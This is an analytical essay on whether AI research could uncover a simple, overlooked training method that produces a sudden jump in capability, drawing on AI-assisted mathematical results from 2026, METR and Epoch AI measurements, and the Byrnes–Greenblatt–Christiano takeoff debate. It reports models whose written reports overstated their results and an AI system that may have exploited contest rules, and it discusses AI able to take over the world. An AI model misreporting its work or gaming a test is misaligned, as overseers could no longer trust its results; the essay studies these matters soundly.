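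The central idea is much shorter than the proof. In 1969 the mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a new argument for an easier version of the problem, which involves counting the points on a curve. He built a polynomial with a zero repeated $m$ times at each of the $N$ points. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats, so $N$ is at most $D/m$. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge looked for one in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining about $\sqrt{x}$ of them together to control the primes up to $x$.

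Liu's introduction explains what the chain achieves. Let $R$ be the amount by which a certain weighted sum over the primes up to $x$ exceeds its expected value. Liu measures the volume spanned by one large family of functions in two ways, which gives a lower bound and an upper bound. Without the details, the comparison is

$$A - E \;\le\; A - mR + E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \le \frac{2E}{m}$$

where $A$ is the main part of both bounds, $E$ stands for errors that grow very slowly with $x$, and $m$ is the number of lifts in the chain. Each lift adds another copy of $R$ to the inequality, just as each repeated zero tightens Stepanov's. Since $m$ is about $\sqrt{x}$, $R$ can't be much larger than $1/\sqrt{x}$. A zero with a real part above ½ would sometimes push $R$ higher than that, so there is no such zero. Zeros on the other side of the line would have mirror images above ½, which rules them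 out too.

Many of the proof's tools are old, but some are recent. Liu relies only on published mathematics, with references from 1935 to 2024. André Weil's work on theta functions appeared in 1964 and 1965, while the results Liu uses on Galois representations and related subjects include papers from 2014, 2018 and 2023. Older methods might have worked as well in some places, so nobody can say exactly when the proof became possible. In its present form, though, it has probably been possible for only a few of the 167 years since Riemann.

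The hard part seems to have been combining the tools. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls the mathematician Terence Tao saying in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, but it does connect distant areas. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists Galois representations, bounds from Iwasawa theory and the theta lifts among the proof's tools, and the final steps use classical analysis. Few people know all of these subjects well, and Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered the mathematics around his own proof. Doubling the number of specialists in each area might therefore have helped less than adding one searcher who knew all the areas.

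Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that forecasters had predicted a proof in 2035 just a week earlier. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had worked on a different approach for more than ten years, but by his own account his 940-page manuscript was far from ready. If so many informed people misjudged how close a solution was, AI researchers may also misjudge how close a new method is.

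### Short counterexamples that people missed

The invariant subspace problem is a better example of what Byrnes had in mind. It concerns linear operators, which move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. An invariant subspace is a flat part of the space that the operator maps into itself. When a globe spins, for example, the points on its axis stay on the axis. If a space has complex coordinates and finitely many dimensions, but more than one, every linear operator on it has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point at its centre. The problem is whether this also holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, provided the operator never stretches anything by more than some fixed factor.

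The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released an operator that has none, which one of its internal models had found. The paper is five pages long, which Antipov (2026) emphasises in the headline *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"). *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate checking programs accepted the Lean version, and that it does deal with Hilbert spaces.

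That second check mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s. But in 2023 Enflo posted a paper concluding that no such operator exists on a Hilbert space.

The new counterexample probably uses tools that are decades old. Its Lean version builds on a public library of mostly standard mathematics, and five pages leave little room to develop anything elaborate. If the tools are that old, specialists missed a short, feasible answer to one of the best-known questions in their subject for perhaps forty years. The problem also gave them little feedback. A candidate operator fails if it has even one nontrivial invariant subspace, however hard to find, and its failure may not suggest what to try next.

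Claude also helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. METR lists a 2026 counterexample by Alpöge and Claude Fable in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn one set of coordinates into another. Their Jacobian determinant measures how much they stretch or squash space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, other polynomials can reverse the change. A counterexample is a set of polynomials that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. Anyone can check one with routine algebra, but there are infinitely many sets to try.

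Most people who worked on the Jacobian conjecture had tried to prove it. Someone who expects a statement to be true has little reason to spend years looking for a counterexample. A company, however, can have some copies of an AI system try to prove a statement while others try to refute it. Like those mathematicians, AI researchers could neglect a type of training method that nearly all of them expect to fail.

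The two counterexamples provide little evidence about well-funded fields, however. Mathematicians can earn a reputation by solving such a problem, but no industry needed an operator without an invariant subspace. Far fewer people had the expertise to find one than work on AI.

### A famous barrier that fell by a hair

In October 2026, an AI system helped refute two well-known assumptions in computer science about how fast certain problems can be solved. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of $n$ numbers contains three that add up to zero. The usual method takes about $n^2$ steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the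 exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

The discovery was a big surprise, but the saving is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method is faster by a factor of $n^{0.0008}$. For a billion numbers that is

$$\left(10^9\right)^{0.0008} = 10^{0.0072} \approx 1.017$$

so it saves about 1.6 per cent of the steps. To save half of them, the list would need about $10^{376}$ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A complicated method also tends to do more work per step, which could easily wipe out a saving of 1.6 per cent.

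The discovery mainly affects theory. Researchers had shown that many other problems have no substantially faster solution if these hypotheses are true, but those results no longer give a reason to rule out faster solutions. The discovery also shows that decades of failure had made experts too confident that no better method existed, although a field can search efficiently and still miss a gain this small.

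Larger gains on 3SUM may follow. The simplest way to multiply two large tables of numbers takes a number of steps that grows with their width to the power of 3. In METR's history of better methods, that exponent falls from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 by 1990. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only another 0.0024 in total. Nobody knows whether the new methods for 3SUM are at the start of a similar fall or near its end.

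### Security flaws and training records

METR's August 2026 note examines the rate at which people and AI systems make discoveries. That rate rose most sharply for software security flaws. The last column of the table converts METR's counts to a yearly rate.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
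| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR found signs of AI involvement in most of the additional disclosures of flaws in cURL and OpenSSL. Programs all over the world use cURL to transfer data and OpenSSL to encrypt it. Both projects' code has been public since the late 1990s, so people had probably overlooked some of these flaws for years, although others may be in newer code.

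Many of the flaws were minor. In cURL, 22 of the 36 had the lowest severity rating, including 12 of the 15 with signs of AI involvement. In one database, the total number of flaws rose by 45 per cent in half a year, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose by 10 per cent. The efficient-search view predicts roughly this pattern, with many small finds left over and fewer large ones. But attackers often take months to use a flaw, so the number used may catch up.

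METR thinks mathematical discovery has probably accelerated but is hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. This increase may reflect easier writing as much as better ideas.

METR saw no clear acceleration in the search for more efficient methods, including in two contests to train models as fast as possible. In nanoGPT, contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on fixed hardware. AI systems had contributed to five improvements, which account for a fairly small share of the total. In the other contest, they train a program to sort the pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection with 94 per cent accuracy on a single chip. An AI system built by the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, but people had made gains of that size before. The chess program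 Stockfish has gained around 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6 per cent faster.

METR found this puzzling because in January 2026 another group had used a simple AI system to improve the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. People may have already found most of the improvements possible in these training contests, as the efficient-search view implies. AI systems may also not yet be good at inventing training methods, or few people may have seriously used them for this. Anthropic has deliberately limited how much Claude Fable 5 will help with developing leading language models, which could slow progress in some of the public contests. The contests are also too small to reveal methods that help mainly in large training runs.

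### Looking for a method that people had already found

A failed search usually doesn't show whether the searcher was poor or there was nothing to find. Epoch AI avoided this problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) by asking AI systems to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently discovered. The two models it tested had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' written reports also overstated their results.

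Epoch AI knew that a better method existed, so the result directly measures how much these models miss. It also shows that a failed AI search is weak evidence that no method remains. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a large, simple improvement remains to be found, and that an AI search would find it one time in ten. If the search fails, the chance falls only to about 28 per cent.

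Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already had information about the human method. They did better but did not fully solve the task. In this case, having the idea was only part of the work, which fits Christiano's belief that useful technology generally takes a lot of effort.

AI systems did much better in a study of correcting bad behaviour in language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

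The researchers had therefore missed better methods, but the agents' ideas were not necessarily better on average. The best of many attempts will often beat the best of a few. If agents tried 100 methods with the same average quality and variety as the researchers' 28, the best of all 128 would come from the agents 78 per cent of the time. A company can run far more agents than it can hire experienced researchers, so the advantage is real even if it comes only from making more attempts. But it depends on having a quick and trustworthy measure of success, and the study used small models with known faults.

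Far more people have also worked on making language-model training cheaper than on correcting these faults. That could explain why the agents in this study did so well while AI systems have added so little to the training records.

### Failed attempts rarely make the news

Published successes can mislead readers about how often people have missed short solutions to old problems. Suppose AI systems try 1,000 old problems and solve 20, five of them in a few pages. The systems found short solutions to 0.5 per cent of the problems they tried, but someone who reads only about the successes will conclude that a quarter of old problems had short solutions. Some of the other 980 problems might also have short solutions that both people and AI systems have missed, or none might.

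Lists of problems written down in advance are more reliable evidence because they include the failures. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of about 100 problems, of which people resolved 13 between 2019 and 2025. METR reports that AI systems helped settle one more and half of another in the first part of 2026. They had settled none of the 78 problems on a list about computational geometry. Neither record suggests that mathematics had many unsolved problems that were easy for the AI systems available by August.

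Progress on the most famous problems then became much faster. Of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, chosen in 2000, mathematicians had solved only one by August 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and the Riemann proof followed in November. AI companies probably gave these problems much more attention than a list of geometry questions, so the two records are hard to compare.

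Yudkowsky has argued that the Riemann hypothesis differs from earlier successes, which might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. People had named the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Its proof is therefore strong evidence about what AI systems can do. It is weaker evidence that people overlook simple ideas, because the proof is long and some of its tools are recent. The five-page counterexample is much better evidence of an overlooked idea, but nobody had singled out that problem in advance in the same way, so it is more likely to be an unusual case.

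### Checking a proof and checking a training method

AI companies can search for proofs so effectively partly because proofs are easy to check. Within a day of the Riemann announcement, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers. The organisations behind Lean and its main library then certified it. Lean can also check each part of an argument before the rest exists, which gives a searcher feedback on partial progress, like the clicks of the combination lock.

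Hiroki Fukui, who wrote the study of Lean and peer review, discovered this when his own proof failed. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. When he rewrote the argument in Lean with the help of AI systems, some special cases passed, but the general step forced him to state a claim that his sixty-page manuscript had never proved. He still had no proof, but he now knew exactly what was missing. He had shown that a certain formula was not itself a perfect square, but he needed to show that it never produces a square number. For example, $t^2 + 1$ is not the square of any polynomial, yet it equals 1, a square number, when $t = 0$.

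Researchers can't check a training method this way, because two runs of the same method give slightly different results. They have to repeat the runs to detect a small gain. If a method improves the result by 1 per cent and individual runs typically vary by 2 per cent, they need about 32 runs of both the old method and the new one before the gain is twice the likely error. Those 64 runs cost $6,400 at $100 each, or $64 million at $1 million each. Even then, the gain might shrink or grow in a larger model.

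A training test can also reward the wrong thing. METR mentions a later CIFAR-10 claim of 1.828 seconds that the contest had not accepted, partly because the AI system may have exploited the rules. Formal proofs have a similar weakness, since a computer can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. An early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on the arbitrary value that Lean gives the zeta function at $s = 1$, where the function is undefined. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false. Mathematicians noticed this and excluded the point well before Alpöge's proof. They had to get the statement right only once, whereas AI developers need new tests as their models change.

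Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. The training contests are a partial counterexample, because progress in them had not clearly accelerated even though anyone can test an entry quickly and cheaply. But METR's figures stop in August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, so they are weak evidence of what the newest systems could find.

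## From an unfound method to a sudden jump in capability

AI systems may become good enough at inventing training methods to find a powerful one that people have missed. This would cause a sudden jump in capability only if the method worked nearly as well when first implemented as it ever would. Otherwise, the gain would arrive in stages. The method would also have to run on existing hardware, need little further engineering, and improve abilities that matter, such as doing research or running a company.

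Real advances often meet only some of these conditions. The transformer ran on existing chips, but developers needed years to build the data centres that made the most of it. The superconductor YBCO broke the temperature record at once, but engineers struggled to turn it into wire.

A forecaster can multiply the chances of the four conditions together only if the conditions are unrelated. In that case, giving each an even chance makes the chance of all four about 6 per cent. Suppose instead that each condition is 90 per cent likely if intelligence has a simple core and 20 per cent likely if it does not, and that there is a 30 per cent chance of such a core. Each condition then has a 41 per cent chance overall. Multiplying the four gives 3 per cent, but the chance that all four hold is 20 per cent, almost all of it from the case with a simple core. The dispute about that core therefore matters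 more than any single condition.

### Two years at most

Byrnes believes in such a core. Once the new kind of AI first does something impressive enough to look like a step towards AGI, he expects superintelligence to take zero to 30 more person-years of research. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. Byrnes contrasts his estimate with AI 2027, a forecast based on LLMs, which puts the same step at millions of person-years.

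He expects the gap between the two points to last at most two years in calendar time, and possibly no time at all, since a single training run might pass both in the same week. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero made a similar jump in the board game Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. However, Go programs as a whole took many years to cover that distance, and the final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and a much longer run.

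Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He borrows a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort applied}}{\text{difficulty of improving further}}$$

Forecasters who expect LLMs to lead to very sudden progress usually think the difficulty of research will rise steeply, but effort will rise even faster as AI takes over the work. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will collapse once somebody has the right approach. If it fell a hundredfold, the same researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast. Progress would then be fast even without AI that improved itself, which would only speed it up further.

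One objection is that developers would use extra scale, speed and copies early on to make up for the weaknesses of a method they only half understood, which would spread progress out. Byrnes agrees that easy sources of ability won't hold developers back, but he replies that gradual progress requires something that does. He can't think of a bottleneck mild enough for the system to look impressive, yet severe enough to keep it below superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. If developers got stuck on details, he expects they would find the answers in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about the brain.

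Byrnes's failure to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists, because bottlenecks are often hard to name in advance. LLMs were already impressive in 2020, and developers then spent years improving their data, training and ability to reason step by step. Byrnes answers that LLMs needed this long series of improvements because they rely so heavily on data and computation, and that brain-like AI would not need it.

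### The weaker version that comes first

Ryan Greenblatt, who had suggested in 2021 that simple discoveries might come late, wrote the strongest reply to Byrnes's essay. He argues that somebody will have a weaker version of the method before anyone has the complete one, and that it will probably use computation far less efficiently. It would first work in a very large data centre. Greenblatt expects someone to use it there to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

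This gives him a candidate for the missing bottleneck. To match top experts, an early system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, although it would already be better than them at some tasks. Developers would need between six and seven years to close that gap if the computation required halved every eight months, as estimated for language models, or ten months if it halved every month. Byrnes expects a rate closer to the faster one, because he thinks researchers quickly get near the best possible efficiency once they know what they are trying to do.

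Byrnes thinks that training the early version on human writing, as Greenblatt proposes, would do harm. In his example, if Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she learns more by asking what he means than by repeating it in similar situations. Greenblatt replies that people do learn by imitation, and that LLMs trained on a lot of code get better at many other things. He argues that developers would need only some way to use the data, even if the brain has none.

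In the same exchange, Byrnes compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that those programs were already fairly strong, so the comparison suggests a slower path, in which LLMs automate a substantial share of human work before the new method overtakes the best people. Progress in LLMs since then makes this path more plausible.

Christiano had already argued that a slightly worse AI would come first. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he applied this to AI that improves itself. He said that if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, one built years earlier could have done it in a month, and the earlier system's effects would have come first.

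This argument depends on financial incentives. Christiano reasoned that if somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it, and would have made enormous profits in those six months. He also thought that investors would back a fast-improving newcomer while it was still slightly worse than the leading system. But the public doesn't always get a warning from investment. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars without disclosing what it had found.

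### When half a method does nothing

Yudkowsky answered by pointing to technologies that do almost nothing until they pass a threshold. In a nuclear pile, for example, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a single neutron starts a chain of about 1,000 neutrons before the reaction dies out. If it leads to 1.001, only 0.2 per cent more, the number of neutrons grows 2.7-fold in a thousand generations and about 22,000-fold in ten thousand.

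The first nuclear reactor didn't surprise its builders. As Enrico Fermi's team added layers of graphite and uranium in 1942, they measured the neutrons and could predict which layer would start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They couldn't have predicted this from the reactor's power output. In the same way, a new AI method could improve steadily on a hidden measure, perhaps the amount of practice it needs to learn a task, while the system remains useless.

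The Wright brothers' aeroplane also had a working predecessor. Their 1902 glider flew more than 600 feet, and the powered machine's longest flight on its first day, in December 1903, was 852 feet. But hardly anyone would pay for a glider, so it drew little investment. By contrast, armies adopted the arquebus, an early gun, even though it was slower to fire and less accurate than a crossbow, because it did more damage and was easier to learn to use. Guns then improved over centuries.

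Digital money falls somewhere in between. A weaker version, e-gold, attracted many customers before Bitcoin, but a company ran it, and American prosecutors charged its operators in 2007. Bitcoin's main addition was a way to do without a company, which made it hard to shut down.

A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay suggested another way a jump could happen. Computer scientists sometimes find a method whose computing needs grow much more slowly with the size of the problem. If AI developers were using a slow method for one crucial problem, finding a faster one could bring a sudden gain, especially if the hardware was already good enough. Christiano knew of no such discovery that had made a large economic difference, and said that even one example would make him a bit more sympathetic to the idea of a sudden jump.

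The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, may be an example of a method that brings a sudden jump in capability. It splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it throughout digital communications. The direct method takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ measurements, whereas the fast one takes about $n \log_2 n$. For 1,024 measurements, that is about 10,000 steps instead of a million. But even part of the method helps, because splitting the problem in two once saves about half the steps, and each further split saves about half of what remains. Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos had described such splitting in 1942, more than twenty years before the method became famous.

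The brain may be evidence that part of a method can be useful without the rest. One of Byrnes's critics noted that evolution proceeds by small changes, each of which has to help or at least do little harm, so an algorithm that evolution found should consist of parts that are useful separately. There might be twenty of them, and AI developers who had discovered five would already have something valuable. Another reader replied that developers may find the parts in a different order than evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but somebody who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing useful until the last piece was in place.

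Finding even twenty missing parts needn't take long if researchers can look for them all at once. If each part takes an average of three months to find, finding them one after another would take five years on average. Looking for all twenty at once would take about eleven months on average, provided the time for each varies randomly as the search model assumes.

In these cases, a weaker version nearly always existed, which supports Greenblatt and Christiano. The cases also support Byrnes, because a weaker version attracts money only if it is better than its rivals at something people want. LLMs have made it harder for a new kind of AI to meet that condition. But the better LLMs are when the new method overtakes them, the smaller the jump in capability will be.

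### Computers waiting for a better method

A compute overhang is a stock of existing hardware that a new method could use at once. Byrnes expects a very large one. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly in 2022, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations. Byrnes estimates that the new kind of AI would need a thousandth of that, or $2 \times 10^{22}$. Forty of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their top speed, could do that in about two weeks. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could train 2,500 such systems at the same time.

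Byrnes goes further and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a system with human ability and speed, and could even train it over many months. A reader questioned this because storing one byte for each of the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 3,000 top gaming cards. This objection is serious if every connection needs its own number, but that may not be the case, since LLMs store more facts than any person remembers, using far fewer numbers than the brain has connections.

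Another reader asked whether existing chips would suit the new method. These chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, and a method that works more like a brain might need different hardware. Hooker estimates that designing a new chip takes two to three years, so a method that needed one would give governments and rivals some warning.

There was no such overhang when the transformer was invented. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* notes that ChatGPT came five years later, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. The essay points out that they have already scaled up, so if someone invented a new approach in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

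Large data centres could also make progress more gradual. A human lifetime's worth of computation costs $200,000 by the earlier estimate, so an early method that needed 1,000 times as much would cost $200 million per training run, which the largest AI companies can afford. They could therefore use an inefficient version years before the method became cheap. The overhang is most dangerous if the first working version is already efficient.

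### Ability without economic growth

A new method might also improve abilities that few people measure. Byrnes's imagined AI would be exceptional at learning, but might know little about a subject until it had a reason to study it. It might be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency one day and know more than any expert the next, so testing its knowledge on the first day would not reveal the jump in capability.

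A sudden jump in capability might not show up in economic figures either. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay was for testing and approval. He expected regulation to slow self-driving cars and house-building in the same way, so AI could become extremely powerful without much effect on economic growth. Christiano thought factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips left plenty of room for growth, and that some countries would allow it. He argued that if superintelligence could appear from nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too.

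Byrnes expects the developers to reach superintelligence while they are still testing and exploring the new method, before they have released anything. If so, the lack of products that Christiano points to would be weak evidence against Byrnes's view. Investors and the public would see no jump in revenue because there would be nothing to buy.

### What ten times the searching would find

AI researchers could change the chance of discovery much more than they change what happens afterwards. In the search model, a tenfold rise in effort multiplies the finding rate $h$ by ten, provided the new searchers don't all look in the same places. If $q$ is the chance that the method exists and is still unfound, the chance of finding it within five years becomes

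$$q\left(1 - e^{-5kh}\right)$$

where $k$ is the increase in effort. The table uses the same inputs as before, with a 30 per cent chance at the start that the method exists and fifteen years of failed search.

| Past finding rate | Chance that it exists unfound | Found in 5 years at the old rate | With twice the effort | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 11% | 27% |
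| 0.05 | 17% | 3.7% | 7% | 15% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2% | 2% |

At the old rate, the fields that searched worst and best each had a 1.3 per cent chance of a discovery. With ten times the effort, the chance rises to 11 per cent for the worst and 2 per cent for the best, because the worst field is no longer too slow to find the ideas it missed. Above about twenty times the effort, the worst field becomes the most likely to produce a discovery.

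Evidence about past search therefore becomes more important as AI takes over research. A forecaster who gave equal weight to all three finding rates at the start would now estimate the chance of finding such a method within five years at 2.1 per cent without a speed-up and almost 10 per cent with a tenfold speed-up. In the earlier example, the chance that all four conditions for a jump hold was 20 per cent. Multiplying this by the 10 per cent gives about a 2 per cent chance of a sudden jump from such a method within five years.

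AI systems have not yet sped up the search this much. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled, which is closer to the table's column for twice the effort, and part of that increase came from other causes. Copies of one model may also agree on which ideas are promising, so ten times as many agents might test ordinary ideas faster but still ignore the one that matters.

### Forecasts that follow the trend

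A trend line through existing systems contains no information about a method that nobody has found. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* nevertheless argues that extrapolating from LLMs could work even if they never reach AGI. In its account, the leading laboratories have little reason to risk trying anything else while larger LLMs keep getting better. If progress stalled, they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, then continue from where LLMs had stopped. This describes large companies reasonably well, but it wouldn't apply to a small group that had been working on brain-like AI all along.

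The same essay estimates how soon a new approach might arrive by using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. If $T$ years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within $s$ years is

$$\frac{s}{T + s}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3 in 12, or 25 per cent. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent in a little over five years. These figures are higher than the search model's partly because the rule assumes that another such advance exists. They also cover any approach of that importance, even if it takes years to have its full effect, as the transformer did.

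A jump would change the expected date of powerful AI by less than its size suggests. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a thousandfold jump equals about ten doublings, or a little over three years of ordinary progress. A forecaster who missed the jump would be wrong by that much, but the mistake would be much more serious for a government that had planned to use those years to write laws and test safeguards.

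In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a page of brief posts, Christiano suggests a way to tell the two views apart in advance by measuring the economic impact of general AI before it starts to transform the world. He puts the fast view's prediction somewhere between $10 million, for a project of ten people in a basement, and $10 trillion, which is slightly less than he expects himself. If LLMs lead to the jump, their revenue already rules out the bottom of that range. If a different method does, the relevant figure is that method's own revenue, which could still be close to zero.

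### Rules that depend on large computers

Governments often use training computation to decide which AI systems to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it. Byrnes's method would use about one five-hundredth of that amount. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, but only if it knows they exist.

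If Greenblatt is right, the rules would work better. An early version that needed $200 million of computation would be far above the European threshold, so its developer would have to report it. Regulators could learn about the method then, but later, cheaper versions would fall below the threshold.

Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train the new kind of AI once the method is public. He sees little hope of controlling the research leading to it, which he describes as people experimenting with small models and publishing their results online. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software, but it spread anyway and a federal court ruled the restrictions unconstitutional.

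One of Byrnes's readers argued that limits on large training runs could encourage companies to search for methods that need less compute, because they could no longer improve their models by making them bigger. Delay can also create an overhang. Christiano thought a sudden jump very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

Much would depend on whether the finder kept the method secret. Byrnes thinks developers could deliberately slow down only if one group was far ahead, guarded its algorithm closely and used its lead for safety tests. Even then, he expects a delay of months at best. Outside experts couldn't check the system during that time, and a government might not know it existed. Publishing the method would let others study it, but it would also let every rival with a data centre try to build the same system.

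The length of a secret lead depends on how quickly rivals would find the method themselves. At a finding rate of 0.2 a year, they would need five years on average, and ten times as much searching would cut that to six months. At a rate of 0.01, they would need an average of ten years even with ten times the searching. So the harder a method is to find, the longer its finder's lead, unless somebody leaks it, which is easy to do if the method can be explained in a few pages.
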